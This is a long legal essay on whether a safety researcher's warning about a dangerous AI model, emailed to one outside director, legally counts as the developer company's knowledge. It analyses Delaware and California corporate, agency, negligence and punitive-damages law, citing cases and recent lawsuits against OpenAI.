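# Board oversight of catastrophic AI risk and the legal effect of notice to individual directors

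## How a company acts and how it comes to know something

A company is a legal person. It can own property, sign contracts and be sued for harm, but it has no mind, so it can act and know things only through people. It usually doesn't matter which people those are, but the question becomes hard when a warning has reached only one person near the top of the company.

Staff at a developer of advanced AI test new models for dangerous abilities, and a worrying result normally passes through several layers of management before it reaches the board of directors, which answers for the company as a whole. An employee who fears that the result will stall on the way may write to one director instead. Whether that message has any legal effect depends on rules much older than AI, which for the leading American developers come mainly from Delaware and California. According to Practical Law's *Fiduciary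 Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a guide for practising lawyers, a majority of Fortune 500 companies are Delaware companies, and other jurisdictions widely follow Delaware's law on directors' duties.

### Who runs a company

Shareholders do not manage the business. Practical Law describes their two basic rights as electing the directors and selling their shares. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually also remove directors without giving a reason, but even they cannot bypass the directors and run the company themselves. Delaware's court for company disputes, the Court of Chancery, ruled in *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015) that shareholders could not use a by-law to give themselves the right to appoint and remove officers.

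Under section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a company's business is "managed by or under the direction of a board of directors", unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. In a large company, the board mostly directs management by appointing and supervising officers, such as the chief executive, who do the daily work. One person may be both an officer and a director. An outside director is neither an executive nor an employee, and learns about the business largely from papers and presentations that the officers prepare. The board can also delegate part of its authority to committees of directors.

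### Why one director cannot act for the board

Directors decide as a group, and an individual director has no power to give orders. Section 141 gives the board two ways to decide. At a meeting, a majority of the total number of directors must be present (the quorum), and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven the quorum is four, so if only four directors come, three votes are enough. A company's by-laws, its internal rules, can lower the quorum, but never below a third, which for seven seats means three directors. The board can also decide without a meeting, by written or electronic consent, but then every director has to agree. One director out of seven can therefore block a written decision but cannot make any decision in the board's name. However, the Delaware Code allows a committee to consist of a single director, so a board could give one member real authority in advance.

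The courts enforce these formalities. In 1971 two factions were fighting for control of Scotten, Dillon Company, which had nine directors. Robert Schroder, who led one faction, called a special meeting for 13 December, at which his side purported to remove the rival leader as chairman, appoint its own officers and abolish the directors' staggered terms. One director, Dillon, received no notice and did not attend. In *Schroder v. Scotten, Dillon Company*, Chancellor Duffy (1972) held that the meeting was unlawful and everything it did void, because the by-laws required notice to each director. Schroder argued that only Dillon could complain, but Duffy held that anyone could raise the defect once the validity of the meeting's acts was in dispute. The rule exists partly for the directors' convenience, but it also gives the company and its shareholders, in the words of a treatise he quoted, the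 "benefit of the judgment, counsel and influence of all" the directors. Duffy did not consider whether Dillon's vote would have changed the result, and he left open whether notice would be necessary at a company whose by-laws did not mention it.

Schroder's side tried to ratify its decisions at another meeting ten days later. Berg, the rival leader, had refused two registered letters announcing the meeting, and Duffy did not let him claim that he had not been told, because a person cannot wilfully avoid receiving a notice and then rely on not having it. The ruling concerned only notice of a meeting, but its reasoning is clearly relevant to a director who avoids opening a letter. Berg still won, because Schroder had told him the day before that the meeting would be postponed, and Duffy held the meeting void for that trickery.

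The law has since become less strict about trickery. In *Ghatty v. Mudili*, Vice Chancellor Will (2025) considered a vote by three members of a five-member board to remove the other two as officers. The notice of the meeting complied with the by-laws, but it did not mention removal and even proposed a bigger role for one of the two. Will refused to uphold the removals, even though the three had enough votes regardless, because the concealment had denied the two directors the chance to prepare an answer and persuade the others. But Will called the acts voidable, meaning that shareholders' approval could cure them, whereas Duffy had called such acts void. The change goes back to a 2014 Delaware Supreme Court decision, *Klaassen v. Allegro*. Duffy's holding about the director who got no notice at all rests on a breach of the by-laws and appears to stand.

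A board with only one member left is the hardest case for the collective principle. Applied Energetics, a small defence-technology company in Arizona, had three board seats, and by February 2016 only George Farley's was filled. He asked at least six people to join him, and they all declined. He then signed consents as "the sole member of the Board", issuing himself twenty-five million shares, and he set himself a salary of $150,000 a year. Neither of the two law firms that helped with the paperwork questioned his authority.

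Vice Chancellor Laster (2020), in *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley*, held these acts invalid. The quorum is a share of all board seats, including vacant ones, so a board of three needed two directors and Farley could not hold a meeting alone. He could not act by written consent either, because directors can do so only if there are enough of them to hold a meeting. His one power as the last director was to fill the vacancies. Laster based the ruling on the statute's structure and on Delaware's "policy in favor of collective deliberation and decision-making". The court could still validate the acts later under section 205 of the statute, because the company had the power to issue shares and pay salaries and only proper authorisation was missing.

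Farley could not act as the board even though he was the only director in office. A director with six colleagues has less claim to do so, however urgent the matter, but unlike Farley has other directors to tell.

### What directors owe the company

Practical Law explains that Delaware courts test a corporate act twice. They ask first whether it complied with the statute, the charter and the by-laws, and then whether the directors met their fiduciary duties, which are the duties of people who look after the interests of others. The removals in *Ghatty* passed the first test but failed the second on fairness.

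The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves of the important facts reasonably available to them and to think before they decide. Courts generally find a breach only where directors were grossly negligent, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness. Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code also protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and committees.

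The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the company's interests before their own and to act in good faith. A director who consciously disregards a known duty acts in bad faith, and Delaware courts treat that as disloyalty even if the director gained nothing by it. The duty of oversight is therefore part of the duty of loyalty. It requires directors to set up a system for reporting key risks to them and to respond to those reports.

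Judges are reluctant to run companies, so they defer to directors under the business judgment rule. When a shareholder challenges a business decision, the court presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision served the company. If the shareholder cannot rebut the presumption, the decision stands, even if it turned out badly. The rule also protects a deliberate decision to wait, but it does not apply if the board never considered the matter, because the board made no decision.

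Section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware statute permits a company's charter to include an exculpation provision, which frees directors from paying damages for breach of the duty of care. These provisions are very common. They cannot excuse disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of law, and they do not prevent a court from ordering directors to do something or to stop.

If directors' failures damage the company, the claim belongs to the company, and the board would ordinarily decide whether to sue its own members. A shareholder can instead bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company. The shareholder must first either ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile.

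Exculpation and the derivative suit together explain why a director's knowledge matters so much. If the charter has an exculpation provision, a shareholder who wants damages for a safety failure cannot win them by proving only that the directors were careless. The shareholder has to prove something like bad faith, such as conscious disregard of a danger, which is possible only if the directors had heard of the danger. An email in a director's inbox is evidence of whether that director had.

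### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Delaware's company statute does not define catastrophic AI risk, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) of September 2025 does. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer.

The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws. To count as catastrophic, a risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must come from what a frontier developer does with a frontier model, whether that is developing, storing, using or deploying it. The danger must be that this will contribute materially to one of two results: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damaged or lost to a value of more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from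 a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and a frontier developer is a person or company that has trained one or begun to. A fall in the company's share price does not count towards the billion-dollar damage threshold. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and risk from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form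 from a source other than an AI model. The statute's whistleblower provisions have a nearly identical definition, but it covers a frontier developer's general-purpose models of any size.

For a warning about weapons, the exclusion for public information is where I would expect a company to make its stand.

It could reply that the model had only repeated what is in textbooks. But the definition concerns risk, so it can apply even if nobody has been hurt.

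### One email and three questions

Suppose a safety researcher works at a Delaware company that has seven directors and develops frontier models in California. The researcher runs a test in which a new model gives serious help with making a biological weapon, and emails the result to one of the outside directors. The other six get no copy.

In law, a company has notice of a fact if it knows the fact or if the law treats it as knowing. This sense of the word is wider than the notice that calls directors to a meeting. A company gets notice mainly through imputation, the rule that treats it as knowing what its agents know. It is arguable whether a message in an outside director's inbox is enough for imputation, because the director is only one member of the board, which acts collectively. The answer matters most to people outside the company, such as victims of an attack who want to show that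 the developer knew of the danger and released the model anyway.

The director who received the email may have a personal fiduciary duty to act on it, even if the company does not yet count as knowing its contents. The director cannot order the model's withdrawal, for the same reasons Farley failed, but can speak to the other directors and ask for a meeting.

Another question is whether the board must act. Six of its members have never seen the test result. If a court imputed the email to the company, that would not establish that those six consciously ignored it, and bad faith depends on what each of them actually knew.

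Different bodies of law govern what directors must do and whether the company knew something. Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to dealings among a company, its directors and its shareholders. A California judge hearing a derivative suit against the seven directors would therefore use Delaware law to decide what the warned director and the board had to do. The law that governs an outsider's claim usually also determines whether the company knew. That would often be California law if victims sued there for negligence, and federal law in a federal prosecution. The same email could help make the company liable to victims under California law even if six of its seven directors had breached no duty under Delaware law.

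## When a warning to one director counts as knowledge of the company

The outside director who opens the researcher's email learns that the model gave serious help with a biological weapon. Whether the law treats the company as knowing it too depends mainly on agency, the body of rules about people who act for others. The usual American summary of those rules is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), which judges often follow although it is not a statute. It defines an agent as someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. A company's officers and employees easily fit that definition, but its directors may not, and much of the disagreement in the cases starts with that question.

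### How a principal comes to know what an agent knows

DeMott, a law professor at Duke University, was the Restatement's chief drafter when she wrote *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (2003). The paper explains imputation through an invented art collector, Isabella, who wants land for a museum. Isabella's agent, Bernard, finds a plot and learns before the purchase that a third person holds an unrecorded lien on it, a claim on the land as security. He keeps quiet because he will lose his commission if Isabella backs out. If only Isabella's own knowledge counted, she might own the land free of the lien. Under imputation, the law treats her as knowing what Bernard knew, so the lien survives.

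Lawyers have traditionally justified this rule in two ways. Oliver Wendell Holmes treated principal and agent as a single person in law, while Joseph Story presumed that an agent with a duty to pass on a fact had done so. DeMott finds both justifications incomplete and adds one about incentives. Agents tend to keep quiet when they think the principal would rather not know, and a principal who could escape liability by staying ignorant would have reason to encourage that silence. Imputation means an outsider doesn't have to prove that the agent and principal had an understanding to keep quiet. This reasoning fits a company whose staff have found something dangerous in a product it is about to sell.

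A warning can also bind a company as a notification, which section 5.02 of the Restatement covers. A notification given to an agent is effective if the agent has authority to receive it, even if the agent never passes it on. An agent has actual authority to do something if the principal has led the agent to reasonably believe that the principal wants the agent to do it. Apparent authority depends on what an outsider reasonably believes, but under the Restatement that belief must be traceable to something the principal said or did. A sender therefore can't create authority alone, for example by writing "formal notice to the company" at the top of an email.

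Some warnings may also not be notifications in the technical sense. Under the draft definition that DeMott quotes, the sender must intend to affect the legal rights and duties between sender and recipient. A landlord who writes to end a lease plainly intends this, but a researcher who only wants the model withdrawn may not.

Such a message could still count under section 5.03, the main rule on imputation, which does not require the recipient to have authority to receive messages. Under the American Law Institute's rule, it depends on whether knowledge of the fact is "material to the agent's duties to the principal". A dangerous test result is clearly material to the duties of a head of safety, but probably not to those of an office manager.

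Section 5.03 covers both what an agent knows and what the agent has reason to know. In another of DeMott's examples, an estate agent sees small piles of sawdust around a building, recognises them as a sign of termites and decides not to look further. The seller who employs her has notice of the likely infestation. If she had never visited the building, she would have no such knowledge to impute to the seller, although he might still be liable if he owed the buyer an inspection and had left it to her. Likewise, a director who sees the subject line "Model gave bioweapon instructions" and closes the message has reason to know of the danger, but this is harder to say of a director who hasn't looked at the inbox for a week.

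How the agent learned the fact makes little difference in most American courts. If Bernard hears about the lien at a dinner party, Isabella still has notice of it, because he has a duty to tell her however he learned of it. English courts have been less willing to find notice. In *Société Générale v. Tramways Union*, an 1884 case that DeMott describes, a company's secretary learned of a claim on some of its shares at a family gathering on the day of a relative's funeral. The court held that the company had no notice, because he was not there on its business. DeMott doubts that a modern English court would go so far in every case, for instance if the company had since assured a lender that it knew of no such claims.

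The law also does not treat a principal as knowing a fact that its agent has forgotten by the time the agent acts for the principal. Because it is convenient to forget bad news, some courts presume that an agent still remembers what the agent learned recently. DeMott prefers this presumption to requiring the outsider to prove that the agent remembered.

### Secrets and disloyal agents

Imputation does not apply if the agent owes someone else a duty not to tell the principal. DeMott cites a North Carolina case in which an employer did not count as knowing what its employees had told the company doctor in confidence. Outside directors often have other employers, clients or boards, so the exception could easily matter to them. If a director learns of a danger while advising a government agency in confidence, that knowledge is not imputed to the AI company. But a researcher who ends an email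 with "please keep this between us" probably doesn't create a duty of secrecy, because the director has not agreed to one. The company could still use the request to argue against imputation, so a sender who wants the company to have notice would do better to leave it out.

Section 5.04 contains a narrow adverse-interest exception for an agent who has turned against the principal. Bernard's worry about his commission does not trigger it, because Isabella created that incentive when she agreed to pay him only on completion. According to DeMott, the result changes if the seller bribes Bernard to hide the lien. *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* (Loewenstein, 2013) describes the exception as covering conduct "entirely adverse to the principal". According to *The Adverse Interest Exception to the In Pari Delicto Defense* (Hall and Archer, 2019),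 New York's highest court applies the exception to an agent who harms the company, but generally not to one who harms others for the company's benefit.

A chief executive who hides a bad test result so that the model can go on sale is harming others for the company's benefit, at least initially. He may also want a bonus, but a mixed motive is not enough for the exception to apply. It would fit better if a competitor had paid him to let the company ruin itself by releasing a dangerous product.

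Even a disloyal agent's knowledge counts against a principal who learns what the agent did and keeps the benefit. It also counts where an outsider dealt with the agent in good faith, because the principal chose the agent and presented the agent as its representative. This second rule would help a customer whom a dishonest officer had assured that the model was safe, but it would do little for someone injured in an attack, who has probably never dealt with anyone at the company.

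### Whether a director is an agent at all

All these rules require an agent, and the Delaware Supreme Court has said that directors as such are not agents. *Arnold v. Society for Sav. Bancorp, Inc* concerned a misleading merger document. The company's exculpation provision protected the directors from damages, so a shareholder tried to hold the company liable for their breach of duty, as an employer is liable for an employee's negligence. Chief Justice Veasey (1996) rejected the claim because an agent acts under the principal's control, whereas the board controls the company. He quoted the previous Restatement (1958), under which neither the board nor an individual director is "as such, an agent of the corporation or its members".

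This gives a company a good argument against imputation, but not a decisive one. Veasey was deciding who should pay for a breach of the directors' duties to shareholders, and one of his reasons was that shareholders would ultimately bear any damages the company paid. That reason does not apply when the claimant is a stranger injured by the company's product. He also limited the statement to directors "in the ordinary course of their service as directors", so it may not cover a director who takes on some other task for the company. Finally, the case concerned a company's responsibility for its directors' actions, not whether their knowledge counts as the company's.

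California judges use different language. The state's Supreme Court wrote in *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986) that "Directors are said to be agents of their corporate principal", and the Court of Appeal repeated the point in *PMC v. Kadisha* (2000). The California Corporations Code also includes directors in its definition of "agent", but only for its rules on indemnification, under which a company covers the costs of people sued over their work for it. *Worlds In Collision* (2011), a post on a blog about California company law, takes much the same view as Veasey, while acknowledging that the California authorities are against it. It compares a director to a member of Congress rather than to the president, since neither directors nor members of Congress can act alone.

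Section 2332 of California's Civil Code also treats a principal as having notice of whatever its agent knows and ought, in good faith and with ordinary care, to communicate. Few, if any, facts would be more urgent for a director to communicate than a product's ability to help with a biological weapon. If a California court treats the director as an agent, the rest of the argument for imputation is fairly easy.

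The choice between Delaware and California law could therefore decide whether a warning to one director counts as the company's knowledge. In *Stewart v. Wilmington Trust* (2015), Vice Chancellor Parsons confirmed that the internal affairs doctrine does not apply where outsiders' rights are at issue. For a negligence claim, he considered where the injury and the conduct occurred, where the parties were based and where their relationship was centred. He applied Delaware law, partly because the board meetings central to the case took place there. An AI developer that trains, tests and sells its models from California would have a weaker connection with Delaware. A California court would instead compare the two states' interests in the dispute, and Delaware's interest in a claim by injured strangers would also be limited under that test.

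### The cases for and against

Trial judges on Delaware's Court of Chancery have stated a broad rule that the knowledge of an officer or director is imputed to the company. In *Teachers' Retirement System of Louisiana v. M. Bernard Aidinoff* (2006), a pension fund complained that the insurer AIG was diverting large profits to C.V. Starr, a separate company owned by AIG's top managers. The fund had to show that Starr knowingly took part in the managers' breach of duty. Vice Chancellor Strine allowed the claim to proceed, and in a footnote he called imputation "the general rule". Lawyers cite another Chancery decision, *Albert v. Alex. Brown* (2005), for the same rule.

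Read alone, that sentence would make the email to the outside director enough, but the three directors whose knowledge was at issue in *Aidinoff* were also Starr's three largest shareholders. The largest, Maurice Greenberg, was its chairman and chief executive as well. Strine's main explanation was that Starr "is fairly charged with the knowledge and conduct of its controlling persons". He was also ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he assumed that the facts alleged in the complaint were true.

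*Stewart* is similar in this respect. Jackson, the president and chairman of a group of small insurance companies, allegedly supplied forged bank confirmations. According to the complaint on FindLaw, accounts that he reported as holding $4.6 million in total held a few hundred dollars each, apart from one that seemed to be closed. After the companies collapsed, Delaware's insurance commissioner sued their auditors and their management firm on the companies' behalf. The defendants relied on in pari delicto, the doctrine that one wrongdoer cannot recover from another. This defense could work only if Jackson's fraud counted as the companies' own. According to Justia's summary of *Hon. Karen Stewart v. Wilmington Trust SP Servs., Inc* (2015), the doctrine barred the claims for breach of contract and negligence, but not those for aiding and abetting a breach of fiduciary duty.

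The adverse-interest exception did not save the barred claims. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Issues Mother Of All In Pari Delicto Decisions* lists it as one of Delaware's three exceptions to in pari delicto, along with those for fiduciary duty claims and public policy. In an earlier case involving AIG, the people with the knowledge were also running the business, and the Court of Chancery treated the senior officers' alleged frauds as the company's own. Justice Holland recounted that ruling when shareholders who wanted to sue AIG's auditor appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court.

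The best-known authority on the other side is an English case, *In re Marseilles Extension Railway* (1871). Two companies shared a director, and the Court of Appeal in Chancery refused to hold that one company knew whatever he had learned at the other. Lord Justice Mellish described a director as "simply a person appointed to act as one of a board", with no power to bind the company otherwise.

Justice Depue quoted that passage in *First National Bank v. Christopher* (1878), a dispute over a promissory note for $349.68. Matthew Perrine was one of nine directors of a bank in Hightstown, New Jersey, and also a partner in a family firm. On 4 January 1877 he learned that the note, which his firm held, had been obtained by fraud. Five days later the bank bought it from the firm at a discount. Perrine told none of his colleagues at the bank. If the bank had known of the fraud, the man who signed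 the note could have refused to pay, but Depue held that the bank did not know. He wrote that directors have great power but hold it together as a board, and that notice to the assembled board would "undoubtedly" be notice to the company.

The man who had signed the note argued that Perrine had a duty to tell the bank. Depue answered that such a duty could not be enough to bind the bank, because a company would then be bound by every relevant fact that any director knew, even a director who took no part in the matter. Perrine might be liable to the bank for any loss his silence caused, but that was between him and the bank.

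The results in these cases are easier to reconcile than their language. Greenberg and Jackson were executives as well as directors. They acted for the companies whose knowledge was in dispute and learned the facts by running them. Perrine held no executive office at the bank and learned of the fraud through his own firm's business. He was also on the other side of the deal, selling the bank the note. Strine could have accepted the result in *Christopher*, and Depue the result in *Aidinoff*.

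None of these decisions resolves the case of the outside director in the example. Like Perrine, the director has no executive job. But the researcher wrote to the director as a director, about the company's own product, and the director has no private interest in keeping quiet. The authorities also conflict on principle, whatever the facts. Depue refused to let the duty to pass on information settle what the company knew, whereas section 2332 of the California Civil Code is based on that duty, and section 5.03 of the Restatement comes close to the same position.

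The warned director's attendance at the meeting that approves the model's release could also matter. Depue noted older cases in which a bank was bound if the director who knew of the defect sat with the board when it bought the note, but not if he was absent. Joseph Story had attacked this distinction as a danger to every bank, and Depue did not have to decide whether it was sound. If it is, the director's attendance could give the company notice even if the director says nothing.

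### When one director controls the others

A director who knows something can also dominate a board whose other members do not know it. NS8 was a fraud-prevention company whose founder and chief executive, Adam Rogas, invented business records to attract investors. Dechert's *Imputation of a Single Director's Fraudulent Intent to the Company* (2023) describes how NS8 then spent $72 million of the investors' money buying back essentially worthless shares. The other directors approved the purchase in good faith, relying on Rogas's figures. After NS8 went bankrupt, a trust acting for its creditors tried to recover payments for the shares, including about $2.2 million that had gone to the innocent directors. To win on its main theory, the trust had to show that NS8 itself made the payments with intent to defraud.

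The Delaware bankruptcy court held in *In re Cyber Litigation* (2023) that Rogas's intent was the company's because his fraud had caused the board's decision. The court accepted that under Delaware law the intent behind a board decision is normally that of the majority, and that most of this board knew nothing of the fraud. But it treated the problem as one of causation. If one person controls another, the controller's intent may count as the other's, and the court saw no stronger case for this than where the controller "tricked or deceived Person B into voting in favor of a transaction" (opinion quoted in Siegel 2024, *Beware*).

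The ruling concerned the company's state of mind, not that of the other directors, whose innocence was undisputed. It is a bankruptcy court's reading of Delaware law, which Delaware's own courts need not follow, and it was about intent to defraud creditors rather than knowledge of a physical danger. Still, the reasoning carries over to a chief executive who deletes the biological-weapons result from the board's papers before a vote on release. If the board has no other source of information, the chief executive's knowledge could be treated as the company's even though six of the seven directors voted without knowing about the result. An outside director who merely fails to mention an email does not control what the board learns in this way, and under the majority rule one director in seven would not determine the intent behind the vote.

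Relying on outside experts does not necessarily prevent imputation. After a whistleblower complained to the federal securities regulator about NS8, the board waited for investigations by Ernst & Young, Kroll and the law firm Crowell & Moring before going ahead, and none of them found fraud. Dechert contrasts this with *Boardwalk Pipeline Partners v. Bandera*, where an outside law firm's opinion did prevent imputation, and finds the difference hard to explain. One plausible explanation is that Rogas controlled the financial information everybody worked from. An AI company that relied on outside evaluators might face the same objection if its chief executive chose which version of the model they could test.

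### English and German law

English judges now pay less attention to whether someone is an agent and more to the purpose for which the company's knowledge matters. In *El Ajou v. Dollar Land Holdings* (1994), the proceeds of a share fraud had gone into a London property project. Ferdman, the property company's non-executive chairman, knew where the money came from and had arranged for the company to receive it. The Court of Appeal treated him as the company's "directing mind and will" for that transaction and held that the company knew what he knew. Lord Justice Hoffmann would not have attributed Ferdman's knowledge to the company on ordinary agency principles alone. He also distinguished an agent's knowledge from a notification given to an agent. In 2003, DeMott thought that English authority for this distinction was not yet established.

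Hoffmann developed the approach in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia v. Securities Commission* (1995), an appeal from New Zealand to the Privy Council in London that English courts treat as a leading authority. Meridian's chief investment officer had secretly used funds under its management to buy a large stake in a listed company. A statute required investors to disclose such a stake as soon as they knew they had it. Meridian's board did not know, but Hoffmann held that Meridian did. He reasoned that a court had to decide whose knowledge was intended to count under the statute, and that a disclosure duty would be worthless if a company could avoid it by keeping its board uninformed. By the same reasoning, if a law required an AI developer to report a dangerous test result as soon as it knew of the result, the head of testing's knowledge would probably be enough. An outside director's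 knowledge would be less likely to count, unless that director had some responsibility for testing.

Large German companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the managers. Under section 78(2) of the *Aktiengesetz*, the statute on stock corporations, a declaration to the company is effective if the sender delivers it to a single member of the management board. The nearest German equivalent of an American outside director sits on the supervisory board, so the rule would not ordinarily cover the researcher's email. If a company has no management board, however, a single supervisory board member can receive the declaration.

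The provision also concerns declarations with legal effect, such as the termination of a contract, and a bare warning may not be one. German courts use separate doctrines to decide what a company knows. But section 78(2) clearly distinguishes the power to receive a declaration from the power to commit the company. Any one member of the management board can receive a declaration for the company, but the members can commit it only by acting together, unless its articles provide otherwise.

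### Where the warning arrives

The company in the example probably has notice of the test result before anyone writes to a director. The researcher is employed to find dangerous abilities, so the result is material to the researcher's duties, and section 5.03 imputes knowledge of it to the company at once. The email to the director matters more if the company disputes what the researcher's job was, or if the sender is an outsider, such as an academic who has found the same ability in a model already on sale. It also matters when a legal consequence depends on what senior people knew, as punitive damages often do.

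Suppose the academic emails an outside director. The email is weak as a notification unless the company has done something to suggest that this director can receive such messages. A name and photograph on the website are unlikely to be enough. A statement that the public may raise safety concerns with any board member probably would be, and so might an address for the outside directors of the kind that the New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to publish. Without anything like that, the academic has to rely on imputation. A Delaware company would cite *Arnold* and *Christopher*, and the academic would cite the broad sentence in *Aidinoff*. The company seems to have the stronger argument under Delaware law, at least until the director takes part in a decision about the model, but the academic does under California law.

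The director could remove much of this uncertainty by presenting the email at a board meeting. Even Depue, who gave the narrowest account of a single director's knowledge, accepted that notice to the assembled board is notice to the company. Forwarding the email to the chief executive or the head of safety should have the same effect, since both are the company's agents under every account and the danger falls within their duties.

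The case is much simpler when the warning is emailed to a chief executive who is also a director. The board seat does not matter, because a chief executive is an officer and therefore an agent, with duties that extend to the whole business. The company has notice once the chief executive reads the message, even if no other director hears of it. An American court would normally reach the same result if the academic had delivered the warning at a dinner party instead. The chief executive's knowledge is still imputed to the company if the chief executive conceals the warning to protect the launch, because the concealment is at least partly for the company's benefit.

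Someone who sends a warning to the address that the company's policy names for safety reports may be in the strongest position. By publishing the address, the company tells its staff to receive reports there and tells senders that they may rely on it. Under the rules of the American Law Institute, the first statement creates actual authority and the second apparent authority. If the report is a notification, it takes effect even if nobody reads it or the person on duty fails to pass it on. The policy's wording can limit this effect. If the policy covers only employees' reports about workplace conduct, an academic could not easily claim to have believed that it also covered reports about model weights or bioweapons.

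What a warning says matters as much as who receives it. A message that describes the prompt, the model version and the answer gives notice of those facts. A message that says only "I am very worried about this model" gives notice of little more than the worry, though it may be enough to require some inquiry.

Even when a warning is clear, imputing it to the company establishes what the company is treated as knowing but does not itself produce a vote or an order. The model stays on sale until someone with authority withdraws it. The company's knowledge is also not automatically imputed to the other six directors. DeMott explains that courts generally impute an agent's knowledge to the principal but not the principal's knowledge to the agent, although some have made an exception under the federal statute on debt collection.

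## What the company's knowledge changes when outsiders sue or prosecutors act

Suppose the company in the example releases the model anyway, and a year later somebody uses it to make a biological weapon. The survivors sue and prosecutors start an investigation. If the company is publicly traded, investors who lost money will probably sue too. All of them want to prove that the company knew of the danger, but whose knowledge they have to prove depends on the claim, so the outside director who received the email matters much more to some claims than to others.

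### Negligence and failure to warn

The survivors can win a negligence claim without proving that anyone at the company knew of the danger. They have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injuries. Reasonable care depends on what a sensible developer would have foreseen, so a company that ran no tests can be liable for a danger that testing would have revealed. The attacker's crime doesn't automatically relieve the company of liability, because the risk of such misuse may be what made the release careless.

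Actual knowledge makes the survivors' claim against the company easier to prove. If they can show that the company knew of the researcher's result, they do not have to argue about what it should have discovered, and a jury will expect more precautions against a danger that an employee had described in writing. Under the ordinary rules of imputation, the researcher's knowledge usually counts as the company's, whether or not the director opened the email.

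The company's knowledge matters less to whether it owed a duty, which the judge decides. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), the California Supreme Court explained that the judge considers foreseeability only in general terms, by asking whether the category of conduct at issue is likely enough to cause the kind of harm that occurred. What the particular defendant could foresee is mostly for the jury to consider when it decides whether the defendant was careless.

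OpenAI is now arguing that it owed no duty in a case where some of its staff allegedly saw the danger. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the town's secondary school. OpenAI's safety system had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence, and the company closed the account in June 2025 without telling the police, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). The plaintiffs in 41 lawsuits allege that two employees who reviewed the account thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

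OpenAI replies that it concluded the case fell below its threshold for notifying the police. Its lawyers have asked a federal judge in California to dismiss the suits, arguing that the company had no duty to notify the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. They add that neither ChatGPT nor Sam Altman, the chief executive, is a licensed psychotherapist. In California, psychotherapists have a special duty to protect people whom a patient threatens. If the judge agrees that the company had no duty, the negligence claims could fail regardless of what the two employees believed. The lawyers also say that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, which bears on what the company could have foreseen. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley has a hearing on 17 December, but the only matters Infobae lists for it are OpenAI's separate request to move the dispute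 to British Columbia and a newspaper publisher's request to open the records.

OpenAI has made a similar request in Florida, where victims' families and survivors of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University are suing it. It argues that established law does not recognise their claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

A failure-to-warn claim treats knowledge much as negligence does. The California Supreme Court held in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an asbestos case, that a manufacturer must warn of risks that it knew about or that the best scientific knowledge of the time would have revealed. Plaintiffs first have to persuade the court that an AI model is a product, which OpenAI denies in the Tumbler Ridge litigation. The theory also fits a weapons attack badly, because the attacker wants the dangerous answer and the victims never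 see the warning. Survivors would do better to argue that the company should have withheld the model or added safeguards.

Warnings matter more when the user is the person at risk. Florida is suing OpenAI and Altman over harm to users, among other things, with claims that include negligence, product liability and public nuisance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI and Altman disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company.

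### Punitive damages in California

Section 3294 of the California Civil Code allows punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim, if the plaintiff proves malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes despicable conduct carried out with a wilful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. This form of malice requires knowledge, because a company cannot consciously disregard a danger that nobody there knew about.

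Subdivision (b) then protects employers from punishment for what their employees did. An employer is liable for punitive damages only if it did one of the following:

- knew in advance that the employee was unfit, and employed that person with conscious disregard for the rights or safety of others;
- authorised or ratified the wrongful conduct;
- was itself guilty of malice, oppression or fraud.

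At a company, an "officer, director, or managing agent" must have had that knowledge or malice, or have authorised or ratified the conduct. The researcher's knowledge is enough for negligence but does not meet this requirement.

The first route requires "advance knowledge" that an employee was unfit, not that a product was dangerous. An email telling a director that the head of testing had twice falsified results would qualify, but the email about the biological weapon would not, so the survivors would have to use one of the other routes.

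Plaintiffs might not need the director. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the California Supreme Court defined managing agents as employees with substantial discretion over decisions that ultimately determine company policy. The manager in that case, who supervised eight shops and at least 65 employees, qualified. A head of safety who decides which models are fit for release probably would too. Plaintiffs also often try to tie the decision to the chief executive, who is an officer. For example, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and deployment.

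If only the outside director knew, section 3294(b) helps the survivors because it refers to a director in the singular and does not require an executive post. The survivors can therefore avoid the dispute over whether a director is the company's agent. But a director's knowledge does not by itself amount to malice or ratification. The California Supreme Court said in *College Hospital v. Superior Court* (1994) that ratification requires actual knowledge of the conduct and of its outrageous nature.

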